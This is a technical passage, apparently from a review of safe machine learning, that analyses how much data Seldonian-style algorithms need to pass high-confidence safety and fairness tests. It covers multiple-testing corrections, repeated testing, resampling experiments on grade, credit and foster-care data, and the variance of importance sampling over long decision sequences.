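Suppose two grade models look equally good in the candidate data, but one has a margin of 0.05 and the other is exactly at the limit. With 378 safety pairs, σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, an algorithm that tests only one of them returns a model in about half its runs, because half the time it picks the one at the limit. If it tests both and gives each test half of δ, the model with the margin passes 90 percent of the time, and the chance of approving a bad model is still at most δ.

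### Testing several cutoffs

*CSPI-MT*, the paper on cutoff policies, describes an algorithm that tests one cutoff (CSPI) and another that tests several (CSPI-MT). Like the batch algorithm of 2015, both use 20 percent of the data to choose what to test and the rest to test it, but they use a less noisy measurement.

Moving a cutoff changes the treatment only for people whose scores lie between the old cutoff and the new one, so everyone else contributes zero to the estimated difference. For the people in between, the 2015 method weights each person's full outcome, including all the ordinary variation between people. CSPI first fits a model that predicts outcomes from background variables, then weights only the part of each outcome that the model did not predict. In the paper's simulations, two background variables account for about 93 percent of the variance in outcomes, so removing their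 effect makes the test much more sensitive. CSPI's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the error rate approaches δ as the data grow but is not guaranteed to stay within δ at any given sample size.

CSPI-MT starts with the cutoff that seems most likely to pass. It then considers cutoffs with larger estimated gains, beginning with those most correlated with the first, and adds each one as long as the whole list still looks likely to pass. On the safety data, it simulates random errors with the same correlations as the real estimates and sets a common bar that keeps the chance of any false approval at about δ. Among the cutoffs that pass, it returns the one with the highest estimated gain on all the data. This last step can safely use all the data because the common bar already covers every cutoff on the list.

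Extra tests require less additional data when their estimates are correlated. With δ = 0.05, a single test needs the average to clear the limit by 1.645 standard errors. Two tests that each get half of δ need 1.96. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, about 1.80 is enough, because their errors mostly occur together. In the basic example with a margin of 0.05, adding the second test then raises the requirement from 308 records to 342, or to 378 if the correlation is ignored.

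The paper compared both algorithms with versions of the 2015 method on two simulated problems and on records of 33,797 unemployed people in a French trial of job-search counseling. At δ = 0.05, CSPI and CSPI-MT returned a solution more than twice as often as the 2015 t-test version on the simulated problems and about 50 percent more often on the French data. The Hoeffding version never returned a new cutoff, although at least half the candidates beat the baseline. Testing several cutoffs helped most in a simulation where the treatment had no average effect for three quarters of the scores, which makes it hard to pick one good cutoff from a small candidate set.

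A third simulation checked the error rate using a treatment that was slightly harmful at every score, so any change was a mistake. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a test, led to a harmful change more than 80 percent of the time. The methods that used a test all stayed below their allowed error rates. The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text but 2,000 under the figure, so it is unclear how small a data set the result covers.

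### Choosing and testing on the same records

If the user can list a finite set of models before seeing the data, the algorithm does not have to split the data. It can test all K models on every record, allowing each an error probability of δ/K (the Bonferroni correction), and return the best one that passes. By the t-test formula, a model with a margin of 0.05 needs the following number of records to pass nine times in ten:

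| Models on the list | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 308 |
| 10 | 536 |
| 100 | 753 |
| 1,000 | 963 |
| 10,000 | 1,169 |

The data requirement grows slowly as the list of models gets longer, though the normal approximation gets less reliable towards the bottom of the table. A list of 1,000 models takes more data than the 600 records a split needed in the earlier table when learning was easy, but less than the 1,340 it needed when the learning cost was half the testing cost. The correction cannot handle a formula with continuously adjustable weights unless the designer first reduces it to a finite list of models.

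*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid both the split and most of the correction. Its algorithm uses all the data to choose a shortlist of models, then uses all the data again to test them. This would ordinarily be invalid, because the shortlist would favor models that look good by chance. To reduce this effect, SNPL adds random noise to each model's lower bound before deciding whether to shortlist it, so that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any particular shortlist. Data privacy research uses the same technique to hide individual records.

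The noise makes it possible to calculate how much reusing the data can inflate the error rate, and SNPL tightens its tests to compensate. With the settings in the experiments, this lowers an allowed error rate of 0.1 to roughly 0.081. But SNPL then has to correct for at most ten policies instead of all 2,949. With two constraints per policy, the smaller correction reduces the confidence width from about 4.1 standard errors to about 2.6. If no policy passes, SNPL keeps the baseline. One version of SNPL has an exact guarantee at every sample size, and the other has an asymptotic guarantee.

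Cho and colleagues' main experiment used data from a randomized trial at a large technology company that was deciding which users should get text messages. A new policy had to raise user retention without increasing the cost of messages by more than half. They drew data sets of different sizes from about 13,000 records and compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction and with splits that used 25, 50 or 75 percent of the data as candidate data. Each result averages 300 runs. With the exact guarantee and about 12,000 records, SNPL's solution rate was 99.3 percent, compared with 34 percent for the best alternative. With the asymptotic guarantee, its largest lead in solution rate was about 30 percentage points, at 1,000 records. None of the policies SNPL returned broke a constraint, while at 500 records or fewer, up to 44 percent of those returned by one splitting method did.

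The order reversed in a simulation with cleaner data. All the methods in this table had 1,000 records and an asymptotic guarantee.

| Method | Solution rate, 2,500 policies | Average gain | Solution rate, 500 policies | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% candidate data | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
| Split, 50% candidate data | 40% | 0.040 | 40% | 0.038 |
| Split, 75% candidate data | 21% | 0.018 | 21% | 0.017 |
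| Bonferroni | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that SNPL suits noisy data and long lists of policies, but its results may also reflect how much noise it adds. By the paper's formulas, the noise in the asymptotic version has a scale of several hundred at 1,000 records and still more than 200 at 13,000. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the true averages of two policies can differ by at most 1. The noise is therefore far larger than any real difference between policies, and the shortlist is close to a random draw from the full list.

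A random draw can still work well if most of the list is good. In the text-message trial, the company had in effect already split its data, using about 99 percent of its roughly 1.2 million records to build the list. That list roughly traces the best available trade-offs between retention and cost, so ten policies drawn from it at random would probably include some that pass. In the simulation, the list was an unscreened grid of cutoffs, and ten drawn at random would often include none that pass. If this explanation is right, a designer could get a similar result by drawing ten policies at random before looking at the test data and testing them with the full allowance. The experiments did not include that comparison.

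### How the length of the list affects the minimum

Constraints on rare outcomes need a minimum number of records, and that minimum grows with the number of candidates being compared. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how fast it grows when choosing among policies or language models for users who care about the worst results. Its method guarantees a score that a policy falls below at most 10 percent of the time.

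Their basic method sorts each policy's n scores and takes one of the lowest as the floor, choosing its rank so that the floor is too high with probability at most δ/K, where δ is 0.05 and K is the number of policies. The lowest score is the most cautious choice, and it is valid only if 0.9ⁿ ≤ δ/K, which is the clean-record rule with δ divided by K.

The lowest score is usually a poor floor, so Shihab and colleagues also calculated how many trajectories are needed to keep the floor at or above the fifth percentile of the sample.

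| Policies compared | Records before any floor is valid | Trajectories for a useful floor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 248 |
| 100 | 73 | 344 |
| 500 | 88 | 427 |

A list 25 times as long needs only about 72 percent more trajectories, but even the shortest list needs hundreds. Shihab and colleagues conclude that tens of independent trajectories are too few to support a useful floor for lists this long. For hospital records, they say the user has to define a unit, such as a patient, that can plausibly count as independent, and then collect enough of those units. Otherwise the user should shorten the list, accept less confidence or abstain.

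Cutting each trajectory into pieces does not help. In simulations with a target of 95 percent, the floors held for all policies at once in 95.7 percent of runs when each record was a whole independent trajectory, but in 83.9 percent when consecutive, strongly correlated pieces were counted as separate records.

StepCOPS uses Holm's method to recover some of the statistical power lost by testing a long list of K policies. Bonferroni compares every p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the policy were at the limit, with δ/K. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The thresholds can rise because each correct approval leaves fewer policies that could be approved by mistake. In a worked example with 24 policies, the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.0029. It fails Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0021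 but passes Holm's, which has risen to 0.0033 by that point. Holm's method approves every policy that Bonferroni does, gives an equally strict guarantee, and works however the policies' scores are correlated.

Shihab and colleagues tried this on 24 language-model configurations, using 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each and 2,500 fresh prompts to test the proposals. Over 500 trials, Holm's method approved an average of 10.8 configurations, compared with 7.4 for Bonferroni, and returned nothing in 2.4 percent of trials, compared with 5.6 percent. StepCOPS returned nothing 18.4 percent of the time with 500 test prompts and 1 percent of the time with 5,000. A panel of AI judges produced the scores, so the guarantee covers those scores and not real harm.

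StepCOPS also leaves a buffer by proposing each floor at the 7.5th percentile of the first sample, although the test only requires the 10th. Proposing at the 9th percentile instead raised the average floor by only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, from 62.4 to 63.0, but the method returned no solution in 12.6 percent of trials.

### Repeating the algorithm: DAEDALUS

None of these methods removes the chance of NSF, and a user who gets it will usually want to collect more data and try again. Retesting on the old safety records plus some new ones can raise the overall chance of a false pass above δ. For a model exactly at the limit, with δ = 0.05, a second test after doubling the safety data raises that chance to about 8 percent. This is below the kδ bound of 10 percent because half the data in the second test was also in the first. If the user keeps adding data and testing at the same δ, such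 a model will eventually pass.

Thomas and colleagues built a repeated version of their 2015 algorithm, called DAEDALUS, for systems that keep collecting data. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial policy, and repeats four steps:

1. It runs the approved policy that it expects to perform best and collects a fixed number of new trajectories.
2. It adds a fifth of them to the candidate data and the rest to the safety data.
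3. It chooses a candidate and runs the safety test.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, the algorithm adds it to the list and empties the safety set. If the result is NSF, it keeps the safety set and starts again.

The guarantee limits the probability of adding a bad policy to at most δ in each round. Over k rounds, this probability can add up to kδ, as Thomas's 2017 correction states. On Mountain Car, with 50 new trajectories per round, ten rounds of NSF would leave 400 trajectories in the safety set but would also use ten tests.

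DAEDALUS discards its safety data after a candidate policy passes the safety test, because those data influence which candidate it tests next. Thomas (2015) explains how in his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The first safety set determines whether the first candidate passes, and so which policy runs next. That policy generates the new candidate data, which the algorithm uses to choose the next candidate. If it reused the first safety set, it would be testing this candidate on data that had helped to choose it.

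DAEDALUS2 skips the emptying step, which allows this dependence. Its strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy, while the initial policy is still generating all the data. Thomas and colleagues still recommend DAEDALUS2 because they expect the bias to be small and the safety set grows in every round. On Mountain Car, DAEDALUS has to start again with only 40 safety trajectories after each success.

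DAEDALUS2 was run on a small grid maze, Mountain Car and a digital marketing problem built from a large company's data. With the bootstrap bound, it found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. On Mountain Car with 200 trajectories, the batch algorithm reached an average performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DAEDALUS2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same tests. The gain came from collecting data under successively better policies, which gives tighter bounds on even better ones.

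Thomas and colleagues did not report results for the stricter DAEDALUS, so the experiments do not show how much reusing the safety data contributes. The evidence that the bias is harmless is also limited in places. DAEDALUS2 approved no bad policies on the marketing problem, but it was run only ten times there. If each run had a 25 percent chance of approving a bad policy, all ten runs would still avoid doing so about 6 percent of the time.

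### Planning retries in advance

A user who wants one guarantee for the whole series of attempts can divide δ among them before the first test. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the user plans up to three tests, after 200, 400 and 600 safety pairs, each using all the pairs collected so far. An equal split gives each test 0.0167. The table shows how often a model with a margin of 0.05 and σ = 0.3 passes at each size, calculated with the t-test formula.

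| Safety pairs so far | Single test at δ = 0.05 | Planned test at δ = 0.0167 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 59% |
| 400 | 95% | 89% |
| 600 | 99% | 97% |

Each row of the middle column assumes a single test at that size. The user with three planned tests can stop at the first pass, and so needs about 300 pairs on average. A single test with 308 pairs would pass only 90 percent of the time, compared with at least 97 percent for the series. But the series sometimes needs 600 pairs, so the user must be able to collect that many.

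The shares can be unequal. With 0.01 for a first test at 200 pairs and 0.04 for a second at 400, the model passes the first test 51 percent of the time and the second 94 percent. Adding the early test lowers the chance of passing at 400 pairs by only about one percentage point.

The plan must fix the number of tests and each test's share of δ in advance. Before each test, the algorithm may choose a new candidate using old and new candidate data, provided it learns nothing from the safety data except that the previous candidate failed. If the user adjusts the model after looking at the safety averages, the old safety records can be used only as candidate data, and the next test still uses its own share of δ.

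A user who doesn't know in advance how often they will test can use a test that remains valid whenever they stop. For normal data with a known σ, the algorithm can keep a running ratio of the records' likelihood if the margin is 0.05 to their likelihood if the model is exactly at the limit. If the model is at or over the limit, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. The user can therefore check after every record and approve the model as soon as the ratio reaches 20, the threshold for δ = 0.05.

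In the basic example, a safe model needs about 216 records on average to pass, and it has a 90 percent chance of passing within about 430. A single fixed-size test needs 308 records for the same chance. The user has to guess the margin when setting up the ratio, and if the true margin is less than half the guess, the model may never pass. The guarantee covers only one fixed model. If the algorithm switches to a new candidate, the new model needs its own ratio and its own share of δ.

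## Solution rates measured on resampled real records

The earlier formulas require the candidate's margin and the spread of its measurements, and on a real problem nobody knows either before the search runs. Researchers therefore measure solution rates directly, by running the whole algorithm many times on samples from records they already have and counting how often it returns a model.

### One data set in place of the population

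The researcher treats one large data set as the whole population and draws many training sets of each size from it. They check every returned model against records that represent the population, then plot the solution and failure rates against training set size.

Thomas and colleagues drew each training set without replacement from 43,303 students and tested the resulting grade classifier on a larger set of the remaining students. Each training set must therefore have had less than half the students, or at most about 21,650.

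For each trial, the Seldonian Toolkit samples the original dataset with replacement to make a copy of the same size. It then runs the algorithm on the first part of that copy, using longer parts for larger sample sizes. Neighboring points on a curve therefore share records, which can make the curve look smoother than the evidence justifies.

The number of trials limits what a failure curve can show. If a learner returns no bad model in 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, above a 5 percent allowance. The upper limit falls to 1.2 percent after 250 trials without a bad model and 0.6 percent after 500. A measured solution rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 trials and 3 with 250.

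The stand-in population is also finite. Two training sets of 20,000 students, drawn from 43,303, share about 9,200 of them. At that size, the averages in the safety test vary about a quarter less from trial to trial than they would with new students, which pushes the measured solution rate closer to 0 or 1 than the true rate. The scoring is imprecise too. If 20,000 students, half of them women, serve as the ground truth, the measured gap between two rates near 50 percent has a standard error of about 0.007, so a model that close to the limit can be wrongly scored as safe or unsafe by chance.

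Resampling with replacement creates a different problem in small data sets. Drawing 1,000 times from 1,000 records yields only about 632 distinct ones. If 400 of the draws are candidate data, about a third of the safety records also appear in the candidate data. As in the rehearsals for choosing a split, this overlap can hide overfitting, so the measured solution rate may be too high.

Resampling cannot show what happens in another population. All the students in the grade data applied to universities in Brazil, and every resample is drawn from them. If next year's applicants differ, the guarantee does not apply to them, and the curves may not either.

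### Predicting grades

Thomas and colleagues first tested their t-test regression algorithm on the complete data. For each student, they trained on all the others and predicted the student left out. With a limit of 0.05 on the gap in mean prediction errors, the algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs. Because any two training sets differed by only one student, these runs are close to a single observation, apart from differences in how each run split its data. They show that about 43,000 students are enough, but not the minimum number needed.

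Thomas and colleagues varied the amount of data in a classification experiment, in which a linear model had to predict whether a student's GPA would reach 3.0. For each of five definitions of fairness between men and women, they ran 250 trials at every data size with δ = 0.05. One version of their algorithm used Hoeffding's inequality and the other used the t-test. They compared both with ordinary classifiers and with two methods built for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. These comparison methods always returned a model.

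Both versions kept their failure rates below 5 percent at every size, for all five definitions. With enough data, both consistently returned models, but with less, solution rates and accuracy were sometimes low. Thomas and colleagues plotted the solution rates and described the data requirement as reasonable, but did not state the sizes in the text. The limit on training sets worked out above implies that the solution rates approached one below 21,650 students.

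A rough calculation gives the other end of the range. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate in the constraint and combines the intervals. Suppose that half the students are women, half have a GPA of at least 3.0, the classifier's rates are all near 50 percent, and the algorithm splits δ equally among all the interval endpoints. The table shows how many safety records the test needs before even a classifier with no gap can pass.

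| Definition | Requirement | t-test | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares predicted to do well at least 0.8 | 815 | 1,420 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares at most 0.15 | 445 | 780 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates at most 0.2 | 500 | 875 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates at most 0.2 | 500 | 875 |
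| Equalized odds | Sum of both differences in error rates at most 0.35 | 815 | 1,325 |

Equal opportunity has a looser limit than demographic parity but needs more records, because only students who actually did well can count as false negatives. Equalized odds has the loosest limit, but it needs four confidence intervals, each computed from about a quarter of the students.

A real classifier needs considerably more safety records. One with a true demographic parity gap of 0.05 would need about 2,000 to pass nine times in ten.

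In this table, the Hoeffding version needs less than twice as much data as the t-test version. For the invented job applicants it needed thirty times as much, about 300,000 against 10,000. The ratios differ because the outcomes are of different kinds. A yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent is about as spread out as its range allows, so Hoeffding's assumption of the largest possible spread adds little to the data needed. Prediction errors on a continuous scale usually vary much less than their range allows, so the same assumption adds a lot.

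A classifier that labels every student a high performer satisfies all five definitions exactly. Its unfairness estimates don't vary, so it could pass the t-test on a handful of records. The data sizes in these experiments therefore show how much data the algorithm needs to return the kind of classifier its search prefers. A search that fell back on the trivial classifier would return solutions more often, but the model would be worse, so the solution curve is best read alongside the accuracy curve.

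### Repeating the grade experiment with other software

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* later repeated the classification experiment with 50 trials per size, testing only the t-test version. The trends were the same for all five definitions. The Seldonian learner needed the most data to return a model, but it was the only one that satisfied the constraints at every size. It reached a solution rate of 1.0 with slightly fewer students than in 2019.

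The developers think the saving probably came from the search method. The 2019 algorithm fit a linear classifier with black-box optimization, which tries models and compares their scores. The toolkit used gradient descent on a logistic regression model. They note that either method is valid.

That may be only part of the explanation. For demographic parity, the toolkit allowed a difference of 0.2, while Thomas and colleagues allowed 0.15. The looser limit alone cuts the minimum data requirement by 44 percent for a classifier with no gap. The comparison is cleaner for the other four limits, which match. With 50 trials, though, a small shift in the curve is hard to tell from noise.

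Fairlearn changed the most. The 2019 experiment used its first public release, which never reached the best accuracy. The newer release came close to the best accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it still had a high probability of breaking the disparate impact limit at most dataset sizes.

### A thousand loan applicants

The German credit data set is much smaller, with 1,000 people each labeled a high or low credit risk. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* trains a logistic regression model on it under a strict version of disparate impact, which requires the ratio between the shares of men and women predicted to be high risks to be at least 0.9, with δ = 0.05. The experiment had 50 trials at each of 15 data sizes between 1 and 1,000 records, for 750 runs in total.

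The learner never broke the constraint, but its solution rate stayed below 1.0 even with all 1,000 records. Before the experiment, the tutorial shows a single run on the original data that passes the safety test. A user would learn little from that run alone about how often the algorithm returns a solution on data of this size.

The strict ratio explains much of the difficulty. Suppose a classifier flags the same share p of men and women as high risks, and let σ be the standard deviation of its predictions. With n_w women and n_m men in the safety data, it can pass a ratio limit r only if

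(1 − r) · p ≥ z · σ · ( 1/√n_w + r/√n_m )

where z is about 2.24 if the four ends of the two intervals share δ = 0.05. If p is 30 percent and a third of the applicants are women, a limit of 0.9 requires about 9,400 safety records, or nearly 16,000 applicants when 60 percent of the data go to the test.

The learner can return a model from 1,000 applicants because the toolkit appears to average predicted probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no decisions, since the tutorial gives a coin-flipping classifier a positive rate of 0.5 for every person. Probabilities can vary much less than decisions. With 600 safety records, a model can pass if its predicted probabilities have a standard deviation below about 0.12, whereas decisions at a positive rate of 30 percent have a standard deviation of 0.46. To pass, the model may have to treat applicants more alike than the data suggest. The constraint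 is also measured on the probabilities, so a bank that turned them into decisions with a cutoff could still treat men and women differently.

The minimum number of safety records also depends on which outcome the constraint counts. The same classifier labels 70 percent of applicants low risk. If the constraint compared low-risk shares, the left side of the formula would more than double, and the minimum would fall from 9,400 to about 1,700.

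Logistic regression and Fairlearn also returned no model in some trials with about ten records or fewer, but for an unrelated reason. Some of these samples contained only high risks or only low risks, which made the software stop with an error.

### RobinHood on lessons, loans and criminal records

RobinHood learns which action to take for each person from a log of past decisions, so it has information only about the actions that were taken. The summary on the NeurIPS site lists three applications. The most revealing is a tutoring system tested in a user study.

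The study taught people an invented arithmetic operator and tested them with ten questions. One lesson explained the operator clearly to men but gave women a false definition. In one version of the experiment, RobinHood's designers reweighted the records of 2,581 participants so that men made up 80 percent. That lesson then does well on average because most participants are men, so a learner that only maximizes the average score has a reason to choose it. The constraint is binding, and the ordinary learners' failure rates did not fall with more data.

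The loan experiments gave the opposite result. One of them limited the difference between men's and women's approval rates to 0.23. With training sets of between 90 and 400 applicants, the ordinary learners soon returned policies that met this limit, because the best policies already did. RobinHood returned such policies too, and its safety test only had to confirm a policy that its search would have chosen without the constraint.

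A further loan experiment required the ratio of approval rates to be at least 0.8 with δ = 0.05, and RobinHood returned policies from at most 400 training applicants. The records appear to be the same German credit data, on which the toolkit's learner could not always return a model from 1,000 records. The formula above may explain the difference, since a policy that approves 90 percent of both sexes needs only about 100 safety records for a ratio limit of 0.8. RobinHood kept 60 percent of its training data for the safety test, which is 240 records out of 400.

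Like the 2019 grade classifiers, RobinHood relied on black-box search. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* notes that this makes it hard to use on large, high-dimensional data. Its solution rates therefore come from problems with few enough adjustable weights for such a search to handle, and they are a poor guide to larger models. In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer also objected to the claim that RobinHood returns "fair" solutions, since it holds a model only to a chosen statistical property. Likewise, a low failure rate here means only that the models kept to the stated limit.

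### THEIA and the consequences of predictions

Weber and colleagues tested THEIA, which constrains the consequences of a classifier's predictions, on two sets of real records, running 500 trials at each data size. In both, the new classifier's consequences for each of two groups had to be no worse than the current classifier's, with δ = 0.1 per group.

The first set described young people leaving foster care, and the classifier predicted whether they would have a full-time job. The records do not show what the predictions did to anyone, so Weber and colleagues generated the consequences with a formula:

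consequence = −( α · prediction + (1 − α) · noise )

Lower values are better. A prediction of 1 means that the person will have a job, and this prediction is assumed to make financial aid more likely. The noise had a different average and spread for each of two racial groups. The setting α controls how much the predictions affect the consequence, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1.

With α = 0.9, THEIA returned no model at the smallest data sizes. Weber and colleagues say in one place that models first appeared at about 1.5 percent of the data, and in another that they first appeared at about 3.1 percent. At 12.5 percent, THEIA returned a model in 90 percent of trials. These fractions of the data match repeated halvings of the data set (1/64, 1/32 and 1/8), so the thresholds are probably accurate only to within a factor of two. Every returned model satisfied both constraints.

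Weakening the link between predictions and consequences (lowering α) lowered the solution rate, because a new classifier can improve on the old one only through the term with α. The largest possible margin therefore shrinks in proportion to α. Going from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the margin nine times smaller, which requires 81 times as many safety records even before counting the extra noise. At α = 0 every classifier has the same consequences as the current one, so it sits exactly at the limit and can pass only by chance. Given enough data, THEIA still returned models at every α above 0, though accuracy fell from about 95 to 90 percent at low α.

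The second set held financial records of 250,000 loan applicants, and the two groups were younger and older clients. THEIA began to return models when given 0.1 percent of the data, about 250 clients, and returned one in every trial when given 0.4 percent, about 1,000 clients. It again met both constraints, even though the simulation changed the effect of a loan between the time the old classifier was in use and the search. That is some evidence that the constraints can hold when a population changes, but Weber and colleagues designed the change themselves, and the guarantee does not cover changes in general.

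### Comparing the data requirements

| Task | Constraint | δ | First solutions | Solution rate near one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, regression | Gap in mean errors at most 0.05 | 0.05 | Not tested | 43,302 students |
| Grades, 2019 classifiers | Five fairness definitions, one at a time | 0.05 | Sizes not stated | Below about 21,650 students |
| Grades, toolkit classifier | The same five, with a looser limit for demographic parity | 0.05 | Sizes not stated | Slightly fewer than in 2019 |
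| German credit, toolkit | Ratio of high-risk rates at least 0.9 | 0.05 | Below 1,000 applicants | Not reached at 1,000 |
| Loan approval, RobinHood | Ratio of approval rates at least 0.8 | 0.05 | At most 400 applicants | Size not stated |
| Foster care, THEIA | No worse than now for either group | 0.1 each | 1.5 to 3.1 percent of records | 90 percent at 12.5 percent of records |
| Loans, THEIA | No worse than now for either group | 0.1 each | About 250 clients | About 1,000 clients |

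Two of the problems had about 1,000 loan applicants each. THEIA succeeded every time on one, while the toolkit's learner did not always succeed on the other, even though THEIA had to pass a test for each of two groups and gave those tests only 40 percent of its data. The margins account for the difference.

With 1,000 clients, THEIA had about 390 safety records, or about 195 per group if the groups were equal in size. To pass both tests in nearly every trial, a candidate needed a margin of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in each group. At a flagging rate of 30 percent, the German credit constraint's ratio of 0.9 allows a gap of only 0.03, or about 0.07 standard deviations for yes-or-no decisions. That margin is about a quarter as large, so it requires about sixteen times as much data.

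THEIA's task was also somewhat easier because its δ was 0.1, compared with 0.05 in the German credit experiment. For a model to pass nine times in ten, the t-test formula requires about 23 percent fewer records at the larger δ.

Group size matters because it determines what share of the records can enter the test. In the credit problem, the interval for women is wider than the interval for men because there are fewer women, and this wider interval is the main obstacle to returning a solution. THEIA's results suggest that extra constraints increase the data needed less than a small margin or a small group does. In the foster care experiment, THEIA also had to reach at least 75 percent accuracy, and it still returned models from a small part of the data.

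### Learners that always return a model

Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and ordinary logistic regression need far less data to return a model, and that model is often accurate. At small sample sizes in the foster care experiment, their models were slightly more accurate than THEIA's, which were about 90 percent accurate. A user with 200 records could reasonably prefer a model that is probably good to no model.

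That choice is risky. On the grade data, the ordinary classifiers typically broke the constraint at every training-set size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints often broke it on small training sets, even for the fairness definitions they were designed to enforce. In THEIA's experiments, the competing methods that always returned a model never satisfied both constraints. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* reported the same pattern in 2022.

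Some of these comparisons put the competitors at a greater disadvantage than others. THEIA's competitors all enforced ordinary fairness definitions, which concern the predictions themselves rather than their consequences, so their failures are little evidence of how well they work. Thomas and colleagues likewise substituted equalized odds wherever Fairlearn did not support the definition in question.

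The German credit experiment is a fairer test because the toolkit's developers reran it with a constraint that matches Fairlearn's. Their original constraint compared men with women, while Fairlearn compares each group with the overall average. In the rerun, Fairlearn's models still violated the constraint frequently, and the Seldonian learner's did not.

When the constraint is binding, a learner that meets the limit exactly on its training data has no margin left, so its model will violate the limit on the wider population about half the time, or more often if the search has overfitted. More data bring the model closer to the limit but don't change how often it violates it. When the constraint is slack, an ordinary learner's failure rate falls as data grow, as it did in RobinHood's loan experiments.

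A user can lower the risk by asking for a stricter limit than they need. In the grade regression, a penalty on the gap with a weight of 1.0 brought the measured gap down to 0.04, inside the limit of 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 left it at 0.26. Even at 1.0, the error bars implied that the gap would exceed the limit more often than δ allows. Checking whether a weight is large enough would require held-out data.

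That check is a safety test. Thomas and colleagues suggest that Fairlearn could supply the candidate for a Seldonian algorithm that rejects models likely to exceed the user's limit. The user would then get Fairlearn's fast search, and the guarantee would require only holding back some records and accepting occasional NSF results. But Fairlearn would also need to aim inside the limit to leave a buffer.

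Without the test, an ordinary learner may well produce acceptable models more often at small sample sizes. If it breaks the constraint on 30 percent of data sets, it gives an acceptable model on the other 70 percent, while a Seldonian learner might return one on only 20 percent at the same size. But the user has only one data set and cannot tell whether the ordinary learner's model is acceptable. A lender with no existing credit rule has to weigh a 30 percent chance of breaking the limit against making no loans.

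## Solution rates in sequential decisions and language models

A student's record contains the grade the student earned, so researchers can use it to check any grade model. A log of insulin doses shows only what happened after the doses the patient took, and a new policy might have chosen different ones. When an outcome depends on a long series of decisions, few logged runs resemble what the new policy would do, so the safety test needs many more logged runs.

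### Why long sequences need more data

The usual remedy is importance sampling, which the 2015 policy algorithm used. For each decision in a run, it divides the new policy's probability of the logged action by the old policy's. The product of these ratios is the run's weight. The weighted outcomes are correct on average, but they can vary enormously.

Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy chooses action A with probability 0.7. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.4 for A and 0.6 for the other action. Under the old policy, this ratio averages 1 and its square averages M = (1.96 + 0.36)/2 = 1.16. The weight for a run of H such decisions is the product of their ratios, and its square averages M^H, which is about 4.4 for ten decisions and 19 for twenty.

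This spread feeds directly into the t-test formula. Suppose harm occurs in 20 percent of runs whatever the actions, and the user's limit is 25 percent, so the margin is 0.05. Each measurement is the run's weight if harm occurred and zero otherwise, and its variance is 0.2·M^H − 0.04. With δ = 0.05 and a 90 percent chance of passing, the test needs

n ≈ 8.56 · (0.2·M^H − 0.04) / 0.05²

Running the new policy itself would take about 550 runs. The table gives the number of logged runs needed instead.

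| Decisions per run | New policy takes A 60% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 660 | 990 |
| 5 | 700 | 1,300 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 880 | 2,900 | 96,000 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 13,000 | 13.6 million |

A small change of policy is affordable even over twenty decisions, but a large one is not.

The t-test can also become unsafe here. In the bottom right case, about two thirds of the total weight comes from runs in which the old policy took A at least 18 times out of 20, which happens in only about one run in 5,000. Suppose the new policy causes harm in 30 percent of runs, which is over the limit. A data set of 1,000 logged runs usually lacks the heavily weighted runs that would reveal the harm, so the policy passes the test in about two thirds of data sets, although δ is 0.05.

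The error reverses direction if the test counts the runs without harm and requires a lower bound of at least 75 percent on their share. Heavy runs missing from the data then make the policy look worse, which leads the learner to return NSF. In the example, this test needs about four times as much data for long runs.

These figures depend on the example, but the exponential growth is general. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proved that the squared error can grow in proportion to 2^H. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, has the same problem. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point in the run. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*,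 found that this does not always reduce the variance and worked out conditions under which it does.

A designer can also shorten the sequence of decisions. Guo and colleagues considered policies that choose among routines lasting several steps each. If every routine lasts at least J steps and the new policy changes only which routines it picks, the worst case falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J). For 30 steps and three-step routines, it falls from about a billion to about a thousand. If the new policy changes only one three-step routine that occurs once per run, only those three steps need reweighting.

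### Insulin doses with one decision a day

Thomas and colleagues used a problem with the shortest possible sequence for their 2017 simulation of diabetes treatment. Before each meal, a person with type 1 diabetes injects

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

where CF and CR are two settings that a doctor guesses at first and then adjusts every three to six months. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

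In the simulation, the doctor specifies a range for each setting, and a computer randomly draws a pair of settings from these ranges each day. The learner may replace the ranges with one of 27 smaller boxes, each covering a quarter of the original area. The behavioral constraint is that the new box must not increase a penalty score for low blood sugar, with δ = 0.05.

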